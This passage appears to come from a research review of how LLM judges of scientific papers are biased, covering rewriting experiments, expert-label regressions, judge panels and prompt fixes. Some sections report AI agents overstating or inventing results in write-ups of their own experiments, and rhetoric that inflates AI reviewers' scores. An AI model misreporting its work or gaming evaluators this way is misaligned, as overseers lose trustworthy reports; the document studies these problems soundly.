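A more drastic change, removing the experiments and every table, is easier to interpret. The Opus model lowered its scores by about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5 and Haiku not at all. Noticing that much missing evidence does not require checking calculations, so the scores must have depended largely on what was left, which could include the idea and the topic as well as the writing style. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a related finding by Mao and colleagues that a model can list serious weaknesses in a paper and still score it above the acceptance threshold.

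*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that a model's verdicts on finance and accounting papers predicted whether they would later be published, and that its assessment of correctness was the informative part. Among 41 accounting papers, the correctness score predicted publication in the top three journals within two years. The exposition score was a weaker predictor, and the originality and significance scores did not predict publication. This suggests that the model was responding to more than good writing. But journal editors and referees also work mainly from the write-up, so a model that recognised convincing papers could predict their decisions without detecting hidden errors.

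### Real and fake economics papers

Fake papers test whether a judge can recognise that a convincing paper has no real study behind it. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave 1,220 anonymised economics papers to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all much weaker than current models. Of these papers, 1,000 came from 100 ranked journals and 100 from ten unranked journals that charge authors to publish. Six language models generated the other 120. The judges rated each paper's quality and estimated how likely it was that an AI had written it.

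All four judges gave steadily lower ratings to papers from lower-ranked journals. This is an achievement given that they had only the text, but it doesn't show whether they were responding to soundness or plausibility, because papers in leading journals are probably both sounder and better presented.

The judges differed much more in how well they detected the fake papers. The best method combined Gemma's quality ratings with GPT-4o mini's estimates of AI authorship. Fakes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most likely to receive top quality ratings and the least likely to be identified as fake.

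A plausibility bias would produce that pattern, since the most convincing fakes would get the best marks. But Claude's papers might also have proposed better research designs, which a judge could reasonably reward. Detecting AI authorship is also different from detecting unsound work. The AI papers in the Zurich tournament analyse real public data, and people can write unsound papers without AI.

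### Papers that overstate their own results

Authors can make a paper more convincing by exaggerating what it achieved. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model write sentences that praised a paper's contribution without giving any data, and added them to its abstract and conclusion. GPT-4o gave each version five scores out of 100, which averaged 85.8 for the original and 88.4 for the altered paper.

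This is weak evidence. The test used a single paper, and two of the five scores with the praise were 85, the most common score without it. If the praise had no effect, random variation would still produce a difference this large about one time in five. The much larger experiment with confident prose is better evidence, and in that experiment the emphatic words mattered less than the hedges.

Overstatement matters in practice because AI agents now write up their own experiments. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a test by Beel and colleagues (2025) in which five of twelve automated experiments failed, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. More recent models also misreport their results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that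 they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, but their write-ups overstated these results.

Epoch AI discovered this because it could measure how well the new methods worked. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that benchmarks of AI research are mostly limited to narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. An open-ended question may have no such measurement, and a judge that reads only the write-up would have to rely on the agent's own account of how well the experiment went.

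## Study designs that separate bias from quality

A study needs more than the judge's scores to split the sum b + c into the judge's bias, b, and the real change in quality, c. It might also use a second version of each paper or scores from experts. The table lists five designs, each of which depends on an assumption that can fail.

| Design | Held fixed | Varied | Assumption | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
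| Paired rewriting | The research | The wording | Rewriting leaves quality unchanged | Bias towards topics |
| Comparing judges | The papers | The judge | The judges spread their marks in the same way | Which judge is biased, or any bias they share |
| Crossing kinds of author with familiarity | The judge | Author and familiarity | The bias is the same for every kind of author | How large the bias is |
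| Conditioning on expert labels | The expert score | Familiarity | Expert scores measure quality accurately | Any bias the experts share |
| Adding a bias term to the ratings | Estimated quality | Familiarity | Quality is unrelated to familiarity | Whether that assumption is true |

### Two versions of one paper

In paired rewriting, a researcher makes two versions of a paper that differ only in presentation, and the judge scores both. The quality q is the same in each, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other:

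s1 - s2 = (q + b·f1) - (q + b·f2) + noise = b·(f1 - f2) + noise

Nobody has to decide how good the paper is. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had a model rewrite papers, 57% to 80% of the sentences stayed the same, depending on the style.

A model that rewrites a text may also change things it wasn't asked to change, such as grammar or tone. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing models that score answers during training, corrects for this with a second rewrite. For example, a model might rewrite a plain paper to sound confident, then rewrite the confident version to sound plain again. The researcher compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Both rewrites contain unrequested changes, and the effects of these changes cancel out if they are the same in both.

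Another solution is to rewrite each paper in two opposite directions. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for six features of 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the new versions, and five models scored them. The table gives the average change from the original paper's score.

| Feature | Change when rewriters added more of it | Change when rewriters reduced it |
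|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported comparisons | +0.29 | -0.30 |
| Assertive claims of novelty | +0.19 | -0.35 |
| Broad framing of the findings | +0.14 | -0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

A study that only added signposting would have estimated its effect at 0.19 points. But scores also rose slightly when the rewriters made contributions less prominent, so part of that gain came from rewriting the paper at all. If rewriting adds the same amount in both directions, that amount is the average of the two changes, 0.12, which leaves 0.07 for signposting itself. For emphasis on comparisons, the average is close to zero, so almost all of the effect comes from the emphasis.

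After rewriting, low scores also tended to rise and high scores tended to fall. Random error alone would produce this pattern, because a paper that scored too low by chance the first time will usually score higher the second time. Comparing the two rewrites with each other avoids this problem.

The size of an effect can depend on which model rewrites the paper. Extra emphasis on comparisons raised scores by 0.44 points when Opus 4.8 wrote the new version and by 0.14 when GPT-5.5 did. Li, Wang and colleagues also let the models change captions, tables and the presentation of numbers, and automatic checks covered only structural features such as citations and labels. Some of the higher scores may therefore be deserved, because clearly presented results are easier to check.

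When paired rewriting finds no effect, the rewrites may have been too subtle. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested this after their judges showed no clear preference between native and non-native English. They instructed three of the judges to give substantial weight to linguistic style and repeated the comparison on 126 papers. GPT-5.5 then scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and the ratios for the other two judges were 4.3 and 2.2. The design would therefore have detected a strong preference, though it could have missed a weak one.

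Small studies can also miss an effect because judges are inconsistent. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each judge score the same paper ten times, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points for four judges and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 504 papers and one score per version, this randomness gives the average difference between versions a margin of error of about 0.06 points for the steadier judges and 0.15 for Gemini. With 50 papers, the margins would be 0.2 and 0.5, larger than many of the effects in the table.

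Paired rewriting can't measure a bias towards topics. If a paper on hornworts were rewritten to be about mice, it would describe a different experiment, which might be better or worse. Even for wording, the design shows only that the judge responds to a change. To find out whether the judge responds more than people do, people have to score both versions too.

### Comparing judges and authors

Thelwall's comparison of two judges works for topics because it leaves the papers alone, but it detects only biases on which the judges differ. Adding more judges doesn't remove this limit. Xu, Tan and colleagues built a rating model for panels of judges that needs no expert labels. The probability that judge k prefers work A to work B is:

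P = 1/(1 + exp(-g·(qA - qB)))

Here g is the judge's sensitivity. A judge with a high g reliably picks the better work, and a judge with a g of zero guesses. The model estimates g for each judge along with the quality of each work, and gives less weight to judges with a low g.

This helps when some judges are noisier than others, but the model has no term for a bias that judges share. If nine of ten judges favour familiar topics, the model will estimate that familiar papers are better. The tenth judge, which doesn't share the bias, will disagree with those estimates, so the model may give it a low g and therefore less weight.

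Zampa's test compares AI and human authors using the same judge. If the judge's bias is the same for both groups, it cancels out of the difference between their slopes. That difference can therefore show that familiarity affects the quality of the two groups' work differently, but not how biased the judge is.

### Comparing papers with the same expert score

Expert labels make it possible to study topics without rewriting anything. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used them to measure self-preference. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained people also rated every answer. For a single judge, the regression is roughly:

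judge's score = a + β·H + g·own + error

H is the average human score, and "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The constant a allows for a judge that is generally lenient or harsh, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self-preference, g, is how many more points the judge gives its own answers than it gives other answers that people rated equally. The full version adds terms for the criterion and for answers by related models.

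GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers by this measure, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The effects were small, around 0.02 points on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1, but similar in size to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Without the human scores, the judges would also have appeared biased toward longer answers, which they scored higher. That link effectively disappeared once Spiliopoulou and colleagues included the human scores, because people had rated the longer answers higher too. Either the longer answers were better or people and models share a preference for length.

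Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest using the method for other biases. To study familiarity, a researcher would replace "own" with a measure of familiarity, f, and use an expert score, E:

judge's score = a + β·E + g·f + error

If g is positive, the judge gives familiar papers higher scores than unfamiliar ones with the same expert score. Even a perfectly fair judge can produce this result, so it does not prove bias.

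### How noisy labels create a false bias

Suppose a judge's score always equals a paper's true quality. Suppose also that familiar papers are better on average, with a correlation of 0.5 between quality and familiarity. One expert scores each paper with a reliability of 0.5, which means that half of the variance in the expert's scores reflects quality and half is random error. All measures have a standard deviation of 1.

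The judge has no bias, so g should be zero. With r for the correlation and R for the reliability, the regression instead gives:

g = r·(1 - R)/(1 - R·r²) = 0.5 × 0.5 / (1 - 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.29

The judge therefore seems to give a bonus of 0.29 standard deviations to a paper that is one standard deviation more familiar. The coefficient would be 0.5 without the expert scores, so including them removes less than half of the false bias.

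Suppose an expert gives a 4 to two papers, one on a familiar topic and one on an obscure topic. The expert's scores are noisy, so the papers may not be equally good. Familiar papers are better on average, so the familiar one is probably better. The judge detects this difference and gives the familiar paper a higher score. Because the regression has no accurate measure of quality, the coefficient for familiarity includes part of that score difference.

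Collecting more papers makes the false result more convincing. With only 100 papers, the regression in this example would show a statistically significant bias about 98% of the time. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days on which the two were related only through temperature. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation. But when they controlled for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained. The false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

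Ice cream sales and swimming are correlated because temperature causes both, whereas familiarity may be correlated with scores because it leads to better research, which then earns a higher score. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that these two causal structures can produce identical correlations and call for the same statistical test.

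A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for scores of research proposals. The scores of the two experts who checked the IdeaScientist judges had a correlation of 0.56, which estimates the reliability of one expert's scores. In *Play Favorites*, agreement among the raters averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If we treat this as the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.54. The true figure may be higher, because all three raters agreed 81% of the time and alpha tends to be low when nearly every answer gets a good mark.

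Noisy labels could therefore explain some of the self-preference in that study. They would make strong models seem to overrate their own answers, as GPT-4o did, and weak models seem to underrate theirs, as Llama 3 8B did. They less easily explain why the older GPT-3.5 Turbo also seemed to overrate itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variation in human ratings can inflate their estimates. Their results were similar when they replaced the human ratings with scores from another family of models, but those scores are noisy too.

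### Reducing the false bias

The simplest remedy is to have more experts score each paper. If their errors are independent, the average becomes more reliable and the false bias shrinks:

| Experts per paper | Reliability of their average | False bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Most studies cannot afford nine experts per paper. A cheaper option is to have two experts independently score a sample of papers, estimate the reliability of the scores from their agreement, and use it to correct the correlations. In the example, the expert scores correlate at 0.71 with the judge's scores and at 0.35 with familiarity. Dividing both correlations by 0.71, the square root of the reliability, gives 1 and 0.5, the values that perfect labels would have produced. The numerator of g is then 0.5 - 1 × 0.5, or 0, so the false bias disappears.

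This correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. If the true reliability were 0.5 but the researcher assumed 0.6, a false bias of 0.11 would remain. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build the correction into the analysis, but warn that sound conclusions can require surprisingly large samples.

Another option is to subtract the expert's score from the judge's and test whether the difference changes with familiarity. If the judge's score equals the paper's true quality and the expert's score is that quality plus random error, the difference contains only the error, which is unrelated to familiarity. Random error in the expert's scores then makes the result less precise but doesn't create a false bias.

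Subtracting the experts' scores from the judge's works only if both use the scale in the same way, and many judges bunch their scores. If a fair judge raises its score by only half a point for each point of quality, its scores fall further below the experts' on better papers, which tend to be the familiar ones. In the example, this judge would seem biased against familiar work by 0.25 points per standard deviation of familiarity. Regression allows for bunching but not for noise in the experts' scores, so it errs in the other direction, making a fair judge seem biased toward familiar work. A bias toward familiar work is more believable if both methods find it.

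A judge may also follow expert scores more closely on some topics than on others. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a correction based on human labels may not hold equally well for all the models being compared. It could also hold less well for some papers than for others if the judge understands familiar topics better. A researcher can check this by estimating β separately for familiar and unfamiliar work.

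Planting a flaw in one version of a paper avoids the need for noisy quality labels, because the researcher knows which version is worse. But this design tests only whether a judge detects that kind of flaw, not whether it rates unfamiliar research questions fairly.

### Adding a bias term to the ratings

In a tournament, it may seem possible to estimate the bias from the verdicts and remove it. The usual approach adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that the judge picks work A, shown first, over work B is:

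P = 1/(1 + exp(-z)), where z = (qA - qB) + b·(fA - fB) + k

The term k is the advantage of being shown first, and b is the judge's preference for the feature f, which could be length or familiarity. With no bias and no order effect, only the difference in quality remains.

A researcher can estimate k, the effect of presentation order, by showing the judge the same two works in both orders. The verdicts aren't enough to estimate b, the bias toward familiar papers, because adding 0.5 to the quality of every familiar paper and subtracting 0.5 from b leaves every predicted verdict unchanged.

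Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* and confirmed it on 48 sets of real verdicts. They measured how much the log-likelihood of the verdicts changed with the value of b, in units called nats. A difference of 3 nats means one value of b makes the verdicts about 20 times as probable as another does. The difference was 0.0000 nats in every set, and increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold did not change it.

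The software still gives an estimate of b, because researchers usually add a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before anyone sees the verdicts. The standard prior treats quality as unrelated to the feature. The estimate is then roughly:

b = covariance of apparent quality with f / variance of f

Apparent quality, as inferred from the judge's uncorrected verdicts, includes both real quality and bias. If familiar work is better by c and the judge adds a bonus of b, the formula returns b + c. Subtracting this amount from the scores of familiar work removes its real advantage along with the bias. If a fair judge correctly rated familiar work 0.5 higher, the correction would erase that difference.

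The correction can still help if the bias is large and the real difference is small. Xu, Zeng and colleagues simulated judges with known biases and found that the benefit shrank as the correlation between quality and the feature rose. The benefit became a loss at a correlation that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across simulations. This threshold was lowest when the bias was weak or there were only 15 works to rank, and highest when the bias was strong. The correction could therefore help or harm at the correlation of 0.5 in the expert-label example, and a researcher without labels doesn't know the correlation.

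Correcting for bias had mixed results on real data. In one set of answer pairs designed to fool judges, GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although people had marked it as better in only 13%. Xu, Zeng and colleagues raised the judge's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86% by correcting for length and formatting, but they used human labels to fit the correction. In a set of news summaries, where people tended to rate longer ones higher, a correction fitted without human labels reduced the share of the best summaries that the ranking identified from 52% to 43%.

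### Weak and strong judges

The main experiment used 30 short answers about the Moon. Each combined six true or false statements, so its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Xu, Zeng and colleagues padded about half of the answers with authoritative clauses that added no information, and kept padding almost unrelated to quality. Exactly five answers were fully correct, and the test was how many of them the ranking put in its top five. These are the results for six of the 15 judges:

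| Judge | Best answers found without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 100% |

With the correction, five cheap judges gained 20 to 32 percentage points, though only two had enough data for the gain to be statistically significant. The strongest models gained nothing, and Haiku, which slightly preferred the plain answers, did worse.

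The strongest models already found all five answers, so they had no room to improve. This doesn't show that they are unbiased in harder cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the Moon answers perfectly, but it strongly favoured confident over cautious prose in the rewriting experiment. The difference between padding and confidence may partly explain this, but the difficulty of the task probably matters too. A fully correct answer about the Moon contains no false statements, while two good research proposals may be so close in quality that a small bias decides between them.

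### Using labels or paired versions to estimate the bias

To decide whether to use the correction, a researcher can collect a few trusted verdicts, from people or a stronger judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected ratings agree with these verdicts at least as well as the original ratings do. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this rule, which they call a gate, 6,000 times for each number of trusted verdicts. With five verdicts, it allowed a harmful correction twice. With ten or more, it never did, although their data can't rule out such errors in up to 6% of sets.

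Even with 40 trusted verdicts, the gate allowed only 59% of the corrections that would have helped. The gate also depends on who supplies the verdicts, because a stronger judge that also favours familiar work could approve the wrong ratings.

The more fundamental solution is to enter two versions of each work in the tournament and give both the same quality in the statistical model. When the judge compares them, quality cancels and z is b·(fA - fB) + k. If a judge picks the padded version over the plain one 70% of the time, averaged over both orders, b is about log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With 40 different answers, each in two versions, the verdicts carried 172.7 nats of information about b, but they carried none when Xu, Zeng and colleagues let each version have its own quality.

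This design uses paired rewriting inside a tournament, so it has the same limit. It can estimate a preference for padding or stock phrases, but not for familiar topics, because nobody can write the same study about two different topics. Correcting for that preference still requires expert labels or an assumption about how quality varies with familiarity.

### Self-preference without expert labels

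Researchers can also look for pairs of different works that are equally good. Much of the work on this approach concerns self-preference, where a common mistake is to treat every vote for a judge's own worse answer as bias. An unbiased judge that can't tell which answer is better will still pick its own about half the time. To correct for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which a judge had given a worse answer than a rival, replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and asked the judge to choose again. They counted as self-preference only the judge's votes for its own answers beyond the number it gave the substitutes.

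When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In one test based on Chen and colleagues' earlier work, the smallest Qwen2.5 model's self-preference was about zero, while the 14-billion-parameter version's was 9.2 percentage points. Without the control, the small model looked twice as biased as the larger one, because it gave its own worse answers a 49.8% chance of winning and the larger model gave its own a 24.9% chance. But the small model gave other models' worse answers almost the same chance as its own.

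The control needs an answer key or trusted labels to identify the worse answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used two reference models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score 20 other models' answers to 100 questions. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 10.

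Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they had it compare two answers by other models, with one designated as the target, and counted how often it chose the target both times. Self-preference is the first rate minus the baseline:

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
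|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | -22.9 points |

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

The baseline may not remove general preferences for style or length, as Yang and colleagues say it does. If a judge favours bullet points and usually writes them, it will often choose its own answers. The same preference doesn't raise the baseline, because the target in the baseline pairs is no more likely than the other answer to have bullet points. The result would look like self-preference even if the judge never recognised its own work.

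The equal scores are also noisy. The two reference models' scores had a correlation of 0.66, and their grouping of answers matched human experts' grouping in 79.8% of the comparisons, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult. If a model's answers are usually better than its rivals' answers, they will probably still be slightly better when the scores are equal. Noisy expert labels create the same problem, which could account for part of LongCat's result. It can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote good answers, usually chose other models' answers.

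A similar study of familiarity could pair proposals that the reference models score equally, one on a familiar topic and one on an unfamiliar topic. But if the reference models overrate proposals on familiar topics, the unfamiliar proposal in each pair will tend to be better. A judge with the same bias would choose the familiar one about half the time and appear fair.

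## Checks for people who run a judge

Most people who run a judge can't do a full study of its biases, but they can build checks into the judging. The most common is a panel, in which several models score each paper and the organiser averages their scores. The average should be fairer than any single score if the models make different mistakes, but a panel helps much less if they make the same ones.

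### Panels of judges

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as the reviewers' scores agreed with each other, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Even with their reviews combined, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

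*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Nine models then acted as the area chair, who makes the final decision on a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of this gap is expected, because the real area chairs had based their decisions on those same human reviews.

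Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, which included using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

All these figures use human judgements as the standard. A model that is right where the reviewers were wrong counts as mistaken, and the main measure of missed weaknesses excludes problems that only the models noticed. Eight models may therefore be more useful than the comparison with three humans suggests, at least for finding problems.

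### Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

Suppose that k judges score a paper, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up k variances and k(k - 1) covariances, then divides by k²:

Var(average) = [k·σ² + k(k - 1)·ρσ²]/k² = σ²·[ρ + (1 - ρ)/k]

Adding judges to the panel shrinks the term (1 - ρ)/k towards zero but doesn't reduce the term ρ, which doesn't contain k.

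Adding judges to a panel does not reduce a familiarity bias that they all share. Suppose each judge adds 0.5 points for every standard deviation of familiarity and also makes independent random errors with a variance of 0.75. The shared bias contributes 0.5², or 0.25, to the error variance, whatever the size of the panel.

| Number of judges | Variance from the shared bias | Variance from random errors | Share of the total due to bias |
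|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 57% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 97% |

The bigger panel is more accurate, but nearly all its remaining error favours the same kind of paper.

The formula also shows how the average of eight models can be less accurate than the average of three people. Suppose that people and models are equally accurate individually, but the correlation between errors is 0.10 for people and 0.35 for models. With σ² set to 1, the average of eight models has an error variance of 0.35 + 0.65/8, or 0.43. A panel of 2.7 people would match that, since 0.10 + 0.90/2.7 is also 0.43. Even an unlimited number of models would match only 3.6 people.

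Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent judges that would be equally accurate, k/(1 + (k - 1)ρ). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were as accurate as 2.18 independent ones. Five of them would have been as accurate as 1.96 independent ones.

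All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. The panel's accuracy of 72.0% barely beat the best single judge's 71.8%, and on two other sets of items the best judge beat the panel. Methods that give better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when they were given the correct answers.

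Kohli used a much simpler task than judging research, and older models than Mueller and colleagues did. But better models may not make better panels. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

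Some shared errors may be faults in the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper type of judge. Three language models judged the same cases and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121 or so. But several people had labelled each of 72 of these cases, and they agreed unanimously on only five. Where people disagree, four judges that give the same "wrong" answer may have chosen an answer that some of the labellers also chose.

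Panels are more useful for finding problems than for scoring, because a problem found by one judge stays on the list even if every other judge misses it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) analysed 900 review sessions and found that two reviews covered more defects when the second came from a different model than when both came from the same one. Small, cheap models offered no such advantage as second reviewers. An organiser could give the combined list of problems to a human reviewer to decide how much each one matters.

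### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Organisers can also use a panel to correct its individual members. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten chatbots that answered questions and judged each other's answers. For each comparison, a small neural network receives embeddings of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question. It sets how far the verdict moves the Elo ratings and replaces the win or loss with a number between 0 and 1. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges' original ratings, so the method needs no human labels.

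On 100 new questions, the correction cut the typical disagreement between judges from 194 to 71 Elo points and raised their average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the simple average of the ten judges' original ratings correlated at 0.89, so an organiser who already has ratings from the whole panel would do better to use that average. The correction makes more sense for someone who trains it once on a panel and then runs a single judge. The correlations are rough because they cover only ten chatbots.

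If three judges add 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points to familiar work, their consensus adds 0.5. Correcting all three to match the consensus removes their disagreement but leaves the average bias at 0.5, and the fairest judge becomes more biased. If the biases are -0.4, 0 and 0.4 instead, the consensus has no bias and all three judges become fair. The correction therefore works when judges err in opposite directions, as they often did when rating their own answers. It can't remove a preference that they share, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it might reinforce one.

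Judges can agree more with each other while becoming less accurate. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, disagreement between judges fell slightly further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human rankings dropped to 0.51, which is worse than with no correction. Someone who tracked only disagreement would have chosen this version.

### Changing the prompt

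Rewriting the judge's instructions is much cheaper than running a panel. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested nine ways of reducing bias by having five models compare pairs of chatbot answers. The most successful method asked the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria before choosing, and ran each comparison with the answers in both orders.

On 400 human-labeled pairs, this combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's to 65.2%. Only these three gains remained statistically significant after Soumik corrected for the number of comparisons. Agreement hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

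The same method lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% on 200 pairs in which the worse answer had been made superficially attractive. The method records a tie when the two orders give different winners, and a tie counts as wrong if one answer is clearly better. Step-by-step reasoning without swapping the order raised Claude's accuracy on these pairs from 74% to 87%.

A judge's overall agreement with people can also improve while its bias gets worse. Soumik showed the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and bullet points and one in plain prose. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. Under the combined method, Claude's score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, even though Claude agreed with people more often. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered the score to 0.49, still a strong preference for the formatted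 answer. In a smaller check, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Removing the formatting before the judge sees the text is more reliable than asking the judge to ignore it. An organiser can convert every paper to the same plain layout. Wording is harder to standardise, because a rewrite may change what a paper claims. But leaving the wording alone can bias the scores. *LLM-REVal* and later the position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) both found that a rewrite by a language model could raise a paper's scores from AI reviewers.

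Soumik tested the nine methods against preferences for position, length, formatting and the judge's own writing, but not against a preference for familiar topics. An organiser can't remove the topic from a paper, but could tell the judge to ignore familiarity. That might work, but in Zahraei and colleagues' experiments, instructions to set aside agreement with an argument often made judges' bias worse. An organiser who adds such an instruction should measure the bias before and after.

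### Whether the judge follows its rubric

A rubric can limit bias only if the judge's verdict depends on it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this with four judges that compared chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. They fitted a regression to the judge's own marks:

overall verdict = β0 + β1·correctness + β2·completeness + ... + β5·style + error

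If the judge always combines its marks for each criterion in the same way, those marks should explain nearly all the variation in its verdicts. They left 26% unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode and 71% with it. Allowing for nonlinear effects and interactions between the criteria made little difference.

The unexplained part may reflect sensible weighting rather than bias. Judges were asked to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so a judge might reasonably weight correctness heavily for a maths question and style heavily for a poem. A regression with fixed weights would leave that variation unexplained. To look for bias, an organiser could check whether the unexplained part rises with a paper's familiarity.

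Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so the five marks carried little more information than one. This may be because good answers are good in every respect, or because the judge forms a general impression and marks every criterion to match. Feuer and colleagues then converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, which hid both problems. The criteria now appeared to explain almost all the variation, partly because ratings average out the inconsistencies of individual verdicts.

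A simple remedy is to ignore the overall verdict and calculate a total from the criterion marks with fixed weights, as Li did for the economics papers. This removes any preference that affects only the overall verdict. It would also have given weight to novelty in TASTE, where the judges could rate novelty but mostly ignored it when choosing. But if a judge gives a familiar paper higher marks for rigour, the total will still be biased.

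### A standing set of test papers

An organiser needs a fixed set of papers with known answers to measure how biased a particular judge is on the kind of work it will assess. The other checks don't measure this. Running the judge on the set again whenever the model or prompt changes would show whether its judgments have changed too.

Part of the set should have expert labels, and the result can depend on who the labellers are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average was reliable, so they weren't rating at random. They seem to have valued different things from the experts.

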